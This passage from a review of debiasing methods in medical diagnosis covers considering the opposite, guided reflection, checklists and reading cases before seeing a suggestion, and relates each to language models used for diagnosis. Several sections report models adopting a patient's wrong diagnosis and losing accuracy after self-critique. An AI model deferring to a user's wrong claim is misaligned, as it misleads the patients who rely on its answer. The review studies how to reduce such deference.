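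Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared such a task with a plain request to be fair. Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. In the first, some participants had to ask themselves whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This reduced their bias. Asking people to be objective and unbiased did not, according to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*

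Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the same approach on anchoring. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, told each one he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what it was worth. Before answering, half the experts had to give arguments against his figure.

| | Told 2,800 marks | Told 5,000 marks | Gap |
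|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate straight away | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Estimate after arguing against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The arguments removed about two thirds of the anchor's effect, although each average comes from only 15 people. Martínez and Martínez recommend forced alternatives for anchoring and considering the opposite only for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The car experiment suggests that considering the opposite can also reduce anchoring.

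In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it would not. Their estimates moved in the direction they had argued, regardless of which figure they had seen, and the gap between the 20% and 80% groups did not change significantly. Arguing against an anchor may therefore push a judgement the other way without removing the anchor's influence. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that this can make an initially accurate judgement less accurate.

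Later results with similar instructions have been weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a favourable first figure put the chance of using a supplier again at 74%, while those who had also considered the opposite put it at 68%. Their ratings of the supplier's service hardly changed. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people judged a suspect's guilt. Telling them to try to falsify their own beliefs did not make them more accurate when the suspect was innocent.

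### Asking for too many alternatives

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking for ten counterarguments can be worse than asking for two. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once it is known. Students read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned who had won, and listed either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won. They then judged how likely each outcome had been. The table shows the average probability students gave to the victory they had read about, except in the first column, where they did not know the result.

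| | Not told the result | Told, no list | Told, asked for 2 reasons | Told, asked for 10 reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (56 students) | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

Students asked to list 10 reasons managed about 7 in the first experiment and 9 in the second. They had more reasons to doubt the result than anyone else, yet they found it the most inevitable. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty of the task as a sign that few alternatives existed. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation, because the backfire disappeared when participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

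Even the easy version did little. Students who listed two reasons were not significantly less biased than those who listed none.

### Guided reflection on one case

In guided reflection, clinicians also list alternative diagnoses, but they tie each one to the findings. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, illustrate this with a 48-year-old man who came to an emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness on the stairs. Two similar attacks that month, both during physical work, had each passed within hours. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years before quitting. He had wheezing in both lungs, but his chest X-ray was clear.

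The diagnostician then follows a fixed order:

1. Write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were correct but are not.
5. Name another diagnosis that could explain the case if the first is wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further candidates.
6. Rank all the candidates and choose one.

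A fourth-year medical student started with asthma and produced a table much like the shortened one here. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is lasting lung damage, usually from smoking.

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, tight chest, attacks after exertion that pass | First attacks at 48, no allergies, no family history | Visible effort in the breathing muscles, slow breathing out | 1 |
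| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, smoking, minor ECG changes | Normal breathing rate, clear X-ray | Coughing blood, a recent period of immobility | 2 |
| COPD | Long-term smoking, middle age, wheezing | Symptoms come and go | Constant cough, phlegm | 3 |

Step 4 is probably the most useful against a wrong suggestion, because a referral for "appendicitis" gives the surgeon no reason to think about which expected symptoms are missing. In the case of the twisted ovary, the surgeon would have to write that the pain had not started around the navel and then moved, as it often does in appendicitis.

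The student's table also lists no heart condition, an obvious omission given that the man's father died of a heart attack at 60 and his own attacks came on with exertion. If the cause was his heart, the ranking would have been wrong however carefully the student weighed the three candidates.

### Trials in residents

The best-known trial of guided reflection is *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), in which Mamede and colleagues tested 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using guided reflection.

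| Average score out of 4 | Quick diagnosis, no similar earlier case | Quick diagnosis, similar earlier case | Same similar cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

Among second-year residents, reflection reversed three quarters of the drop in scores that availability bias seemed to have caused. First-year residents did better on the cases meant to mislead them, yet reflection still raised their scores, so part of the benefit must have come from something other than removing availability bias.

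The same team found that reflection also corrected diagnostic errors in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, where residents had read a Wikipedia article. According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection also corrected errors caused by distracting details and disruptive patients. These experiments come closest to testing reflection against a wrong suggestion, since a distracting detail points to a particular disease much as a letter does. But nobody else proposed a diagnosis for the case in any of them.

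The 2010 trial also made the residents' task easier than it would be at work, because they reflected only on four cases that the researchers had chosen for being misleading. Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected in an editorial that doctors must reflect selectively because it takes time, and that the trial did not show how they could tell when to do it (quoted in Reuters Health, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, subtitled "Taking a Second Look is Not Enough", describes a study in which 47 residents could decide for themselves which of 16 diagnoses to reconsider.

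It is unclear whether the reflection procedure itself matters. In the 2010 trial, every resident reflected after a first attempt, so the effect of the structure cannot be separated from the effect of a second attempt. In *Think twice* (Mamede, Hautz and Berendonk, 2020), physicians in Switzerland returned to their cases in different ways, and accuracy rose whichever kind of reflection they used. Mamede and Schmidt, who did much of the research on the method, acknowledge that simply going through a case a second time has produced equal gains. They also acknowledge a null result from a trial by Ilgen and co-workers, in which almost 400 clinicians listed their three most likely diagnoses first and then the findings for and against each. Mamede and Schmidt argue that this order kept clinicians from thinking of new diagnoses, because a new diagnosis should come to mind when a finding fails to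 fit the old one. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result.

### Difficulty and knowledge

Reflection mostly helps with hard cases. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) had 42 Brazilian residents diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection improved accuracy on complex cases, made no difference on simple ones, and had no significant effect overall. Mamede and Schmidt describe a later experiment in which reflection again improved residents' accuracy only on complex cases. Medical students who reflected were more accurate on simple cases than when they answered intuitively, but less accurate on complex ones, apparently because they lacked the knowledge to judge the alternatives they had thought of.

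*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) describes a larger trial, in which 186 students were given four cases. One group wrote down a first impression, and the others filled in a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses.

| | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
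|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The students who reflected named the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but chose it in little more than 40%. They often named the right diagnosis without choosing it because they could not tell that it was better than the others. They changed a right answer to a wrong one 40 times and a wrong answer to a right one 30 times.

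Lambe and colleagues also looked for the backfire that Sanna and colleagues had found, but did not see it. Confidence changed very little in both groups, and by about the same amount. But the students asked to list six alternatives listed only three on average, so few of them can have struggled through all six.

A simple calculation shows why reflection works better on hard cases. Let *a* be the share of diagnoses that are right before the extra step, *r* the share of wrong diagnoses it corrects, and *b* the share of right diagnoses it spoils. The change in accuracy is

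(1 − a) × r − a × b

Requiring alternative diagnoses leaves accuracy unchanged when r / b = a / (1 − a), where a is the share of first diagnoses that are right, r is the share of wrong diagnoses that the step corrects, and b is the share of right diagnoses that it changes to wrong ones. If half of the first diagnoses are right, accuracy improves when r is greater than b. If 80% are right, r must be more than four times b.

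### When the exercise becomes a formality

Even someone who knows the right disease can fill in a table without thinking. In *Using Virtual Patients to Explore the Clinical Reasoning Skills of Medical Students*, a computer program prompted students to reassess their diagnoses as they questioned a simulated patient. Most said the prompts helped, but some reassessed more or less at random. Similarly, a surgeon who has to write down an alternative before booking the operating theatre can write "gastroenteritis" every time without considering whether the patient has it.

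Considering an alternative may not help people who find it implausible. In one experiment covered by *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, participants explained why risk-taking might make people better or worse firefighters, then judged evidence that showed no connection. Explaining a second possibility made them more accurate. A follow-up suggested that this worked only if they found the second possibility plausible.

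Doctors also do not seem to keep up the procedure without a prompt. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied examples of guided reflection and explained the method on video. One to three weeks later, they were no more accurate on new cases than a control group, and they mentioned no more findings that contradicted their diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the residents may already have been reflecting on their own because the cases were difficult.

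### What carries over to a model

Several of these obstacles do not apply to a model. A developer can require the table for every case, so using it does not depend on remembering the procedure or judging when it is needed. Listing ten alternatives costs a fraction of a cent. The backfire in the hindsight experiments depended on people noticing how hard the task felt, and there is little reason to expect it in a model that writes the tenth alternative as fluently as the first. A large model has also been trained on text about far more diseases than a medical student has studied, so its list will more often include the right one.

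Choosing from the list remains a problem, and models add two difficulties of their own.

The order of writing matters because what a model has already written affects what comes next. If it names appendicitis first and then lists the evidence, the list may just be a plausible defence of appendicitis. Asking for the findings before any diagnosis partly avoids this problem. But the suggestion is already in the prompt, and it can in effect settle the answer before the model starts writing. The model may then produce a table that favours appendicitis, much like the surgeon who writes "gastroenteritis" every time.

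The other problem is deciding what counts as the opposite. Suppose the model has correctly diagnosed torsion and the user insists on appendicitis. If the model then has to argue against its own diagnosis, the most obvious alternative is the user's, so the exercise pushes it toward the wrong answer. If it has to argue against the user's diagnosis instead, it will resist wrong suggestions better but reject more right ones. Only a procedure that lists findings for and against both diagnoses has much chance of helping the model tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

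The experience with doctors suggests that requiring a model to list alternatives should make it include the right diagnosis more often but have much less effect on its final answer. Going through the findings for each candidate should help on hard cases involving diseases the model knows. An open-ended request to find fault with an answer should do harm where most answers are already right. If such a request does improve results, some of the gain should come from trying again rather than from the challenge.

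### Ranked lists and self-critique in models

Requiring a ranked list of diagnoses is not enough to stop a model from deferring to a persistent user. Manoranjan and colleagues had models update such a list after every message, and the models still adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in nearly a quarter of conversations. The list may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no version without it for comparison.

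Self-critique has done worse than that in some tests. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers for problems, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On questions of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after the first review.

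The break-even rule makes the first of these results less surprising, because a model that is right 95.5% of the time breaks even only if it corrects wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. GPT-3.5's collapse needs another explanation, most likely that a request to find problems implies that there are some. Huang's experiments used old models and no medical questions, but a patient's vague doubt had a similar effect on newer models' diagnoses in the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues.

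There is less evidence on making a model argue the opposite. Lou and Sun found that asking models to reflect was not enough to remove a numerical anchor's influence, and recommended giving them information from several angles. Mussweiler and colleagues used a similar approach with the mechanics, but here the developer has to supply the opposing information.

### Assigning a second agent to object

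Developers can also assign the job of raising objections to a separate agent, another copy of the model with its own instructions. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, built small teams of GPT-4 agents in which one agent played devil's advocate. The teams discussed 16 cases, five times each, in which cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 discussions. By the end, the best team had the right diagnosis among its top two in 61 of them, or 76%.

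That is a large improvement, but the experiment could hardly have shown a decline. Every first diagnosis was wrong, so *a* was zero and the devil's advocate had no correct answers to overturn. The final score also allowed two diagnoses, and the 76% comes from the best of several team designs. The devil's advocate worked alongside a specialist and a discussion leader, so its own contribution is unclear.

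*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known challenger, which is part of Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator. One model plays a panel of five doctors, including a challenger who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out. The system was tested on 304 difficult published cases, in which it had to request each finding. The panel running on OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% accuracy. Without the panel, o3 reached 79% but spent far more on tests. A more expensive version, which combined the results of several panels, reached 85.5%.

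The standard panel therefore saved a great deal of money but added very little accuracy, and another of the five roles was specifically responsible for controlling costs. The gain to 85.5% came with much more computation. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not show what the challenger contributed. They also do not measure deference, because nobody proposed a wrong diagnosis at the start of a case.

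### Separating the challenge from the extra computation

Having a model debate itself produces more text and more attempts than having it answer once, and either could improve accuracy even if no answer is really challenged. Huang and colleagues controlled for this in a second experiment, again on school mathematics, by comparing a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote among separate answers from the same model. Each method was allowed the same number of answers.

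| Number of answers | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The debate was more accurate than a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time, but it did not beat a vote. This resembles the finding that doctors gain as much from simply taking a second look as from guided reflection.

However, the result may not hold for deference. Voting cancels out random mistakes, and many errors on mathematics problems are random. If a referral letter biases every copy of the model towards appendicitis, nine copies will vote for appendicitis. A challenger could do better in that case if it did not defer to the letter too. But a challenger that is a copy of the same model, with the same letter in its prompt, may well defer to it.

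A fair test would give a model the same cases under three conditions: one answer, a vote among several answers, and a challenge that uses as much computation as the vote. Each case would again need three versions, with a right suggestion, a wrong suggestion and no suggestion, because otherwise a challenger that objects to everything would look successful. The 42 cases that Schmidt and colleagues took from experiments on residents would be a useful start, because reflection is known to have helped residents with several kinds of misleading material in those cases. However, 42 cases are too few to detect a modest benefit.

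## Checklists for reasoning and checklists of diagnoses

With guided reflection or a devil's advocate, the doctor still has to think of the right alternative. A surgeon who never thinks of ovarian torsion cannot weigh the evidence for it. Some checklists address this by naming the diagnoses to consider, while others only prompt the doctor to think again.

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed both kinds of checklist, inspired by the ones that pilots and surgical teams use. The left column below paraphrases part of the paper's process checklist. The right column is an invented content checklist for chest pain, in the paper's style. An asterisk marks a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss.

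| Process checklist | Content checklist for chest pain |
|---|---|
| Take your own full history | Heart attack* |
| Was I thorough? | Pulmonary embolism* |
| Did a bias affect my judgement? | Tear in the aorta* |
| What is the worst-case scenario? | Collapsed lung* |
| Plan a follow-up in case you are wrong | Acid reflux |

The left column would be the same for a headache. Its first item is aimed partly at deference. Ely and colleagues warn that a diagnosis gains inertia once somebody has proposed it, and later doctors may ignore other possibilities. They had not formally tested their checklists, and they saw a weakness in the comparison with aviation. A copilot can see whether the pilot has released a lock, but it is much harder to tell whether a doctor has really considered a bias.

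### The SLOW trial

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a process checklist called SLOW. Its four prompts ask whether the doctor is sure, what the data lack and whether they link together, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case is. Doctors and medical students solved ten written cases online, most designed to trigger a particular bias. A randomly chosen half of the participants had to go through the prompts after each case.

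The researchers planned for about 168 participants, enough to detect a gain of about one correct answer in ten. They recruited 300, but about three quarters gave up early or rushed and gave unusable answers, leaving about 75 (76 in the paper's text, 74 in its tables). SLOW users averaged 2.8 correct answers and the others averaged 3.1.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers with SLOW to 0.45 more. So even with so few participants, the trial is evidence against a gain as large as the one it was designed to detect. The dropout makes this less certain, because the people who stayed in the trial with the checklist may have differed from those who stayed without it.

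Two of the cases involved diagnostic momentum, a tendency close to deference in which an earlier diagnosis sticks as the patient moves between doctors. Participants using SLOW solved these cases in 15 of 74 attempts, and participants without it in 18 of 74.

SLOW did not measurably slow people down either. Participants who used it took 24.5 minutes over the ten cases and the others took 22.7, a difference that chance could explain. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants just clicked through the prompts.

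O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 students and doctors in Edinburgh, who thought aloud as they solved the cases, 15 of them using SLOW. The interviewees liked the tool, and the researchers judged that it made their thinking more careful and their plans safer, so the interviews alone would have made SLOW look successful.

The same thing could easily happen with a model. A prompt that asks for a structured assessment produces longer and tidier reasoning, which clinicians may well prefer, but their preference is not evidence that the diagnoses are more accurate.

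### Comparing the two kinds

Two trials directly compared checklists for reasoning with checklists of diagnoses. In the first, by Shimizu and colleagues in 2013, medical students gave their first impressions of written cases and then reconsidered the cases with each kind of checklist. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, the checklist of diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases and the debiasing checklist did not. On easy cases, checklists made the students less accurate.

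In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) describe Shimizu's differences as very small and inconsistent, with a benefit on easy cases in one group and on difficult cases in the other. They ran the second comparison, in which 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology trainees each read 20 ECGs. After each reading, one group checked it against a process checklist that asked about five named biases. A second group used a content checklist of features to examine, such as heart rate, rhythm and signs of poor blood supply. The control group was asked only to check carefully.

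In this trial, the brief histories for five of the ECGs included a plausible but incorrect diagnosis. In one, a triage nurse was concerned about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that the patient did not have. Another raised the possibility of recurrent pericarditis, inflammation around the heart, but the ECG showed a heart attack. The table gives the average number of errors per ECG, counting both missed and wrongly added findings.

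| | No checklist | Process checklist | Content checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents, neutral history | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| First-year residents, wrong diagnosis in the history | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| Cardiology trainees, neutral history | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Cardiology trainees, wrong diagnosis in the history | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Neither checklist significantly reduced errors overall. The process checklist hardly helped residents when the history contained a wrong diagnosis, even though its users had just learned the definitions of the biases and practised on six misleading ECGs. Residents using the content checklist made 27% fewer errors on ECGs with a wrong diagnosis in the history than the control group. This would be expected if the list made up for gaps in their knowledge, but it is one of several comparisons, and the groups had 15 and 11 residents. The error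 counts also do not measure how often anyone accepted the suggested diagnosis.

Participants changed only 97 of 1,220 readings, and those readings averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after.

An earlier trial of a similar content checklist had much better results. *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested 15 cardiology fellows with at least eight years' experience reading ECGs. AHRQ summarises the result as 0.39 errors per ECG with the checklist and 1.04 without. Those averages are misleading because they combine the number of errors in first readings with the change in errors on a second look.

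The second looks alone give a clearer comparison. The fellows corrected 19% of their errors when they rechecked their readings with the checklist, and 2% when they rechecked other readings without it. The checklist improved 19 of 89 readings and made 4 worse, while an unaided second look improved 8 and made 7 worse. The list's content therefore seems to have mattered, beyond the benefit of trying again. But the two sets of ECGs were different, and the fellows always did the unaided check first.

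The ECGs in the 2013 study came from the difficult section of a textbook, and the fellows made 1.58 errors per ECG on a first reading. The experienced trainees in the 2019 study averaged 0.60, which left far fewer errors for the checklist to correct.

Other trials of content checklists mostly point to modest gains. In an experiment by Kok and colleagues, medical students detected 41.9% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays without a checklist and 50.1% with one, according to AHRQ. Another checklist raised residents' accuracy in examining the heart from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information while using it. A checklist may likewise fail to help a model that cannot ask the patient questions.

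*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 14 checklists that had been tested for their effect on diagnosis. Seven helped, six did not and one had mixed results. Checklists of concrete tasks, such as taking a history or checking an interval on an ECG, reduced errors in 5 of 7 studies, compared with 4 of 10 for checklists that addressed the doctor's thinking. The two groups overlap and the numbers are small, so this is only weak support for giving doctors concrete tasks.

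#### Normal traces and real patients

Neither a checklist for reasoning nor a checklist of diagnoses seems to have made general practice residents in Rotterdam see more disease in normal ECGs, even though a list of diseases might lead doctors to find disease in healthy people. The 42 residents read nine ECGs, three of them normal, and read the same ones again a week later with one of the two checklists. On the normal ECGs, their average score rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with the reasoning checklist and to 0.73 with the checklist of diagnoses.

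The residents' accuracy did not improve significantly on the abnormal ECGs either. Everyone had seen the traces before and there was no group without a checklist, so practice could explain the small gains. Dutch general practice residents learn this content checklist during their training, so they probably learned little new from it. Their confidence did match their accuracy more closely on the second occasion, but practice might also explain that.

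AHRQ lists one trial with real patients, in which Ely and Mark A. Graber (not the earlier co-author of the same name) found no significant benefit from lists of diagnoses. Seven doctors read aloud a list for the patient's complaint, usually in front of the patient, and seven worked as usual. The average error rate was 11.2% with the lists and 17.8% without, but the trial had only 100 patients and could easily have missed a real difference.

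Doctors with a list considered 6.5 diagnoses on average, compared with 3.4 for doctors without one. Yet among 53 patients, the list led a doctor to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one only once. In that case, the doctor had blamed swollen legs on kidney failure until the list prompted a check of the patient's medicines. No doctor gave up a correct diagnosis because of the list.

### Lists with and without the right diagnosis

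Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, directly tested whether a list helps by supplying the missing diagnosis. They had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down and ranked the diagnoses they considered. A third did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in half of the cases, and the students knew that the list might not include it.

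| | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | not asked | 49% | 59 |
| Told to list and rank diagnoses | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Given a list without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 |
| Given a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the right diagnosis. When it did not, students were slightly less accurate than those with no list, though this could be due to chance. The general instruction to list and rank diagnoses made little difference.

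The second column of the table helps explain the gain. Students with a complete list were 22 percentage points more accurate than those who had to think of every diagnosis themselves. Assuming a student's final diagnosis was always on their own list, about 16 of those points came from considering the right diagnosis more often, and the other 6 came from choosing it more often once they had considered it.

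Kämmer and colleagues conclude that the overall benefit of lists is in doubt, because no list can cover everything and incomplete ones may do harm. Their averages suggest a more favourable conclusion. A complete list gained 26 points over no list and an incomplete one lost 6, so lists would help on average if they contained the right diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases (6 divided by 26 + 6). After adjustment for case difficulty, the gain was 23 points and the estimated loss only 3, but the loss could plausibly have been as large as 15. If it were, lists would have to contain the right diagnosis in about 40% of cases. A good list for a common complaint should do so at least that often, although patients with a rare disease that is missing from it may still be worse off.

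The effect on confidence is more worrying. Students with an incomplete list were significantly more confident than students without one, but no more accurate. A long list can look complete, so a doctor who has rejected 16 of 17 diagnoses may feel sure of the last one.

### What this predicts for models

Process checklists probably won't help a model much, because a question such as "Did a bias affect my judgement?" is little more than a general warning.

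Content checklists should help when the model would otherwise miss the right diagnosis. Suppose a strong model overlooks it in 5% of cases and a weak model in 30%. Suppose also that the list includes the overlooked diagnosis 90% of the time, and that the models then choose it 80% of the time. The list would add 3.6 percentage points to the strong model's accuracy (5% × 0.9 × 0.8) and 21.6 to the weak model's. If the strong model was already right in 85% of cases, its gain would disappear if the list changed its answer to a wrong one in just over 4% of those cases. Lists are therefore better suited to small models, rare diseases and local facts unlikely to appear in training text, such as a current outbreak.

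How well a checklist of diagnoses counters deference should depend on when the suggestion arrives. In the referral-letter experiment by Staal and colleagues, wrong suggestions shortened the interns' lists of diagnoses. Similarly, a referral letter that mentions appendicitis at the start may keep ovarian torsion off the model's list. A checklist for lower abdominal pain would put torsion back. But if the model has already diagnosed torsion and the user then insists on appendicitis, a checklist that includes torsion gives the model no new information.

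In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, a checklist helped somewhat in the first half of a test but not in the second, apparently because of the time and effort it took to use. The time and effort should be less of an obstacle for a model than for doctors.

### Structured prompts and supplied knowledge

The experiments on models described so far partly test these predictions. The ranked lists that Manoranjan and colleagues required often failed to stop models from adopting a patient's wrong diagnosis. Other structured prompts helped slightly or inconsistently, but those experiments tested misleading numbers or stigmatising language instead of a suggested diagnosis.

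The evidence on supplied knowledge is better and fits the prediction about timing. Ping and colleagues found that supplying the verified answer helped much more against a false claim in the first question than against a later challenge. The verified answer resembles a content checklist with one entry, which is always correct. An ordinary checklist would probably help less, because the model would still have to choose among the entries.

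Clinical guidelines supply a different kind of knowledge, about what to do once the diagnosis is fairly clear. The emergency consultations run by Peng and colleagues do not show how much guidelines help, because every model had a guideline and the patients demanded treatment or scans without proposing a wrong diagnosis.

None of these experiments gave a model a list of candidate diagnoses that sometimes lacked the right one. This gap matters for retrieval, in which a program searches a medical library and adds what it finds to the prompt. If the program searches with the full text of a referral letter that says "appendicitis", many of the results are likely to be about appendicitis. The prompt then repeats the GP's suggestion, with references. A safer program would search using only the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and return several conditions that fit them.

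Kämmer and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt for testing a model. Each case would have nine versions, combining a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none with a complete list of diagnoses, an incomplete list or no list. The wrong suggestion should appear on both lists, since leaving it off would hint that it is wrong. Comparing the versions would show whether a list makes the model less likely to accept wrong suggestions, how much harm an incomplete list does, and whether either list also makes the model reject correct suggestions.

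## Getting an independent diagnosis before the suggestion is seen

Warnings, forced alternatives and checklists leave the suggestion in view and rely on the doctor or model to resist it. It may be easier to judge the case first and look at the suggestion afterwards. The surgeon would question and examine the young woman with abdominal pain, write down a diagnosis, and only then open the GP's letter. The letter could still change the surgeon's mind, but it could not have affected which questions the surgeon asked.

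The drawback is that suggestions are often right, and a doctor who starts without one may look in the wrong place.

### Reading scans without the history

Radiologists have debated this trade-off since the 1960s, because the form that requests a scan often says what the referring doctor suspects. Most experiments favour reading the form. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests with and without information about the patient. Having the information improved accuracy overall and never significantly reduced it, although real histories helped less than invented ones. A later review, summarised in Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, found that histories improved performance in 15 of 22 studies, made no difference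 in six and reduced it in one.

However, wrong histories can do harm. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which radiologists reported on CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then saw the request form. The form made the report more accurate in 10 cases. But in five cases the form was wrong, and in three of those the report got worse. In another study, radiologists found 84% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays when the history hinted at them and 38% when it did not, but the history had also suggested all nine of their false alarms.

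When readers see the patient's history also matters. Berbaum and co-workers had nine people read 64 X-rays of children and measured roughly how often a reader would rate an abnormal film as more suspicious than a normal one. The result was 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when the history came after the first look, and 0.745 when it came before. The late history may have helped so little because the readers did not search the film again with the same care.

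These comparisons may still exaggerate the benefit of reading the form first. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) points out that the doctor who receives a blind report can still combine it with the history. The fair comparison is therefore between history plus blind reading and history plus informed reading. Ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms seemed 4.6% more accurate when the reader could see an earlier mammogram, but the advantage was much smaller once the researchers combined the mammogram result with both readings.

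An informed reading can also lead doctors to count the same evidence twice. In the invented case, the GP's letter justified tripling the odds of appendicitis, which raised its probability from 30% to 56%. Suppose a radiologist reads the letter, finds nothing decisive on the scan, and reports "probably appendicitis" because of the letter. A surgeon who treats that report as new evidence and triples the odds again will reach 79%.

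### Lists shown before and after a first diagnosis

Timing also seems to matter for checklists of diagnoses. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) gave 297 GPs nine simulated patients whose symptoms partly fitted a more common disease than the one they had. For example, one patient with ovarian cancer seemed to have irritable bowel syndrome. The GPs could ask for any information they wanted. Some first saw a list of about 17 possible diagnoses, which always included the right one. Others gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the diagnoses they had not yet ruled out.

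GPs with the early list were right in 69% of cases, GPs with the late list in 65%, and GPs with no list in 63%. Only the early list was significantly better than no list. The evidence that the early list is better than the late one is weaker, because their confidence intervals overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%).

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues then built the early list into GPs' record software (*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, 2017). When 34 GPs saw actors playing patients, accuracy rose from 49.5% without the software to 58.3% with it, and consultations were not significantly longer. The software also led GPs to record about 12 symptoms and signs per patient instead of fewer than two, so some of the gain may have come from writing down more findings.

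An early list of possible diagnoses adds options whereas hiding a suggestion removes one, but both give the doctor an alternative before they settle on a single idea.

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), from the same group, tried to find out how early lists work by running three online experiments with family doctors in England. The doctors read a short description, typed a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Some then saw a list of other possible diagnoses before everyone received more information. The list had no consistent effect on how certain the doctors were, how much information they requested or how often they changed their diagnosis.

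In one respect the list did the opposite of what the researchers intended. The additional information in the second experiment was designed to be neutral, but doctors with a list saw it as stronger support for their own diagnosis than doctors without a list did. Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that seeing their diagnosis on the list reassured doctors, so in the third experiment they removed that diagnosis from the list. Doctors then changed their diagnosis in 18.9% of cases, compared with 9.4% when it was on the list and 18.0% when there was no list.

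The two sets of results are compatible if a list's effect depends on whether the doctor has already committed to a diagnosis. The doctors in the later experiments had already stated one, much like the GPs who received the late list, while the GPs who benefited from the early lists had not. But the later experiments were also shorter and less realistic, which could explain why the lists had so little effect.

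### Certainty about a first diagnosis

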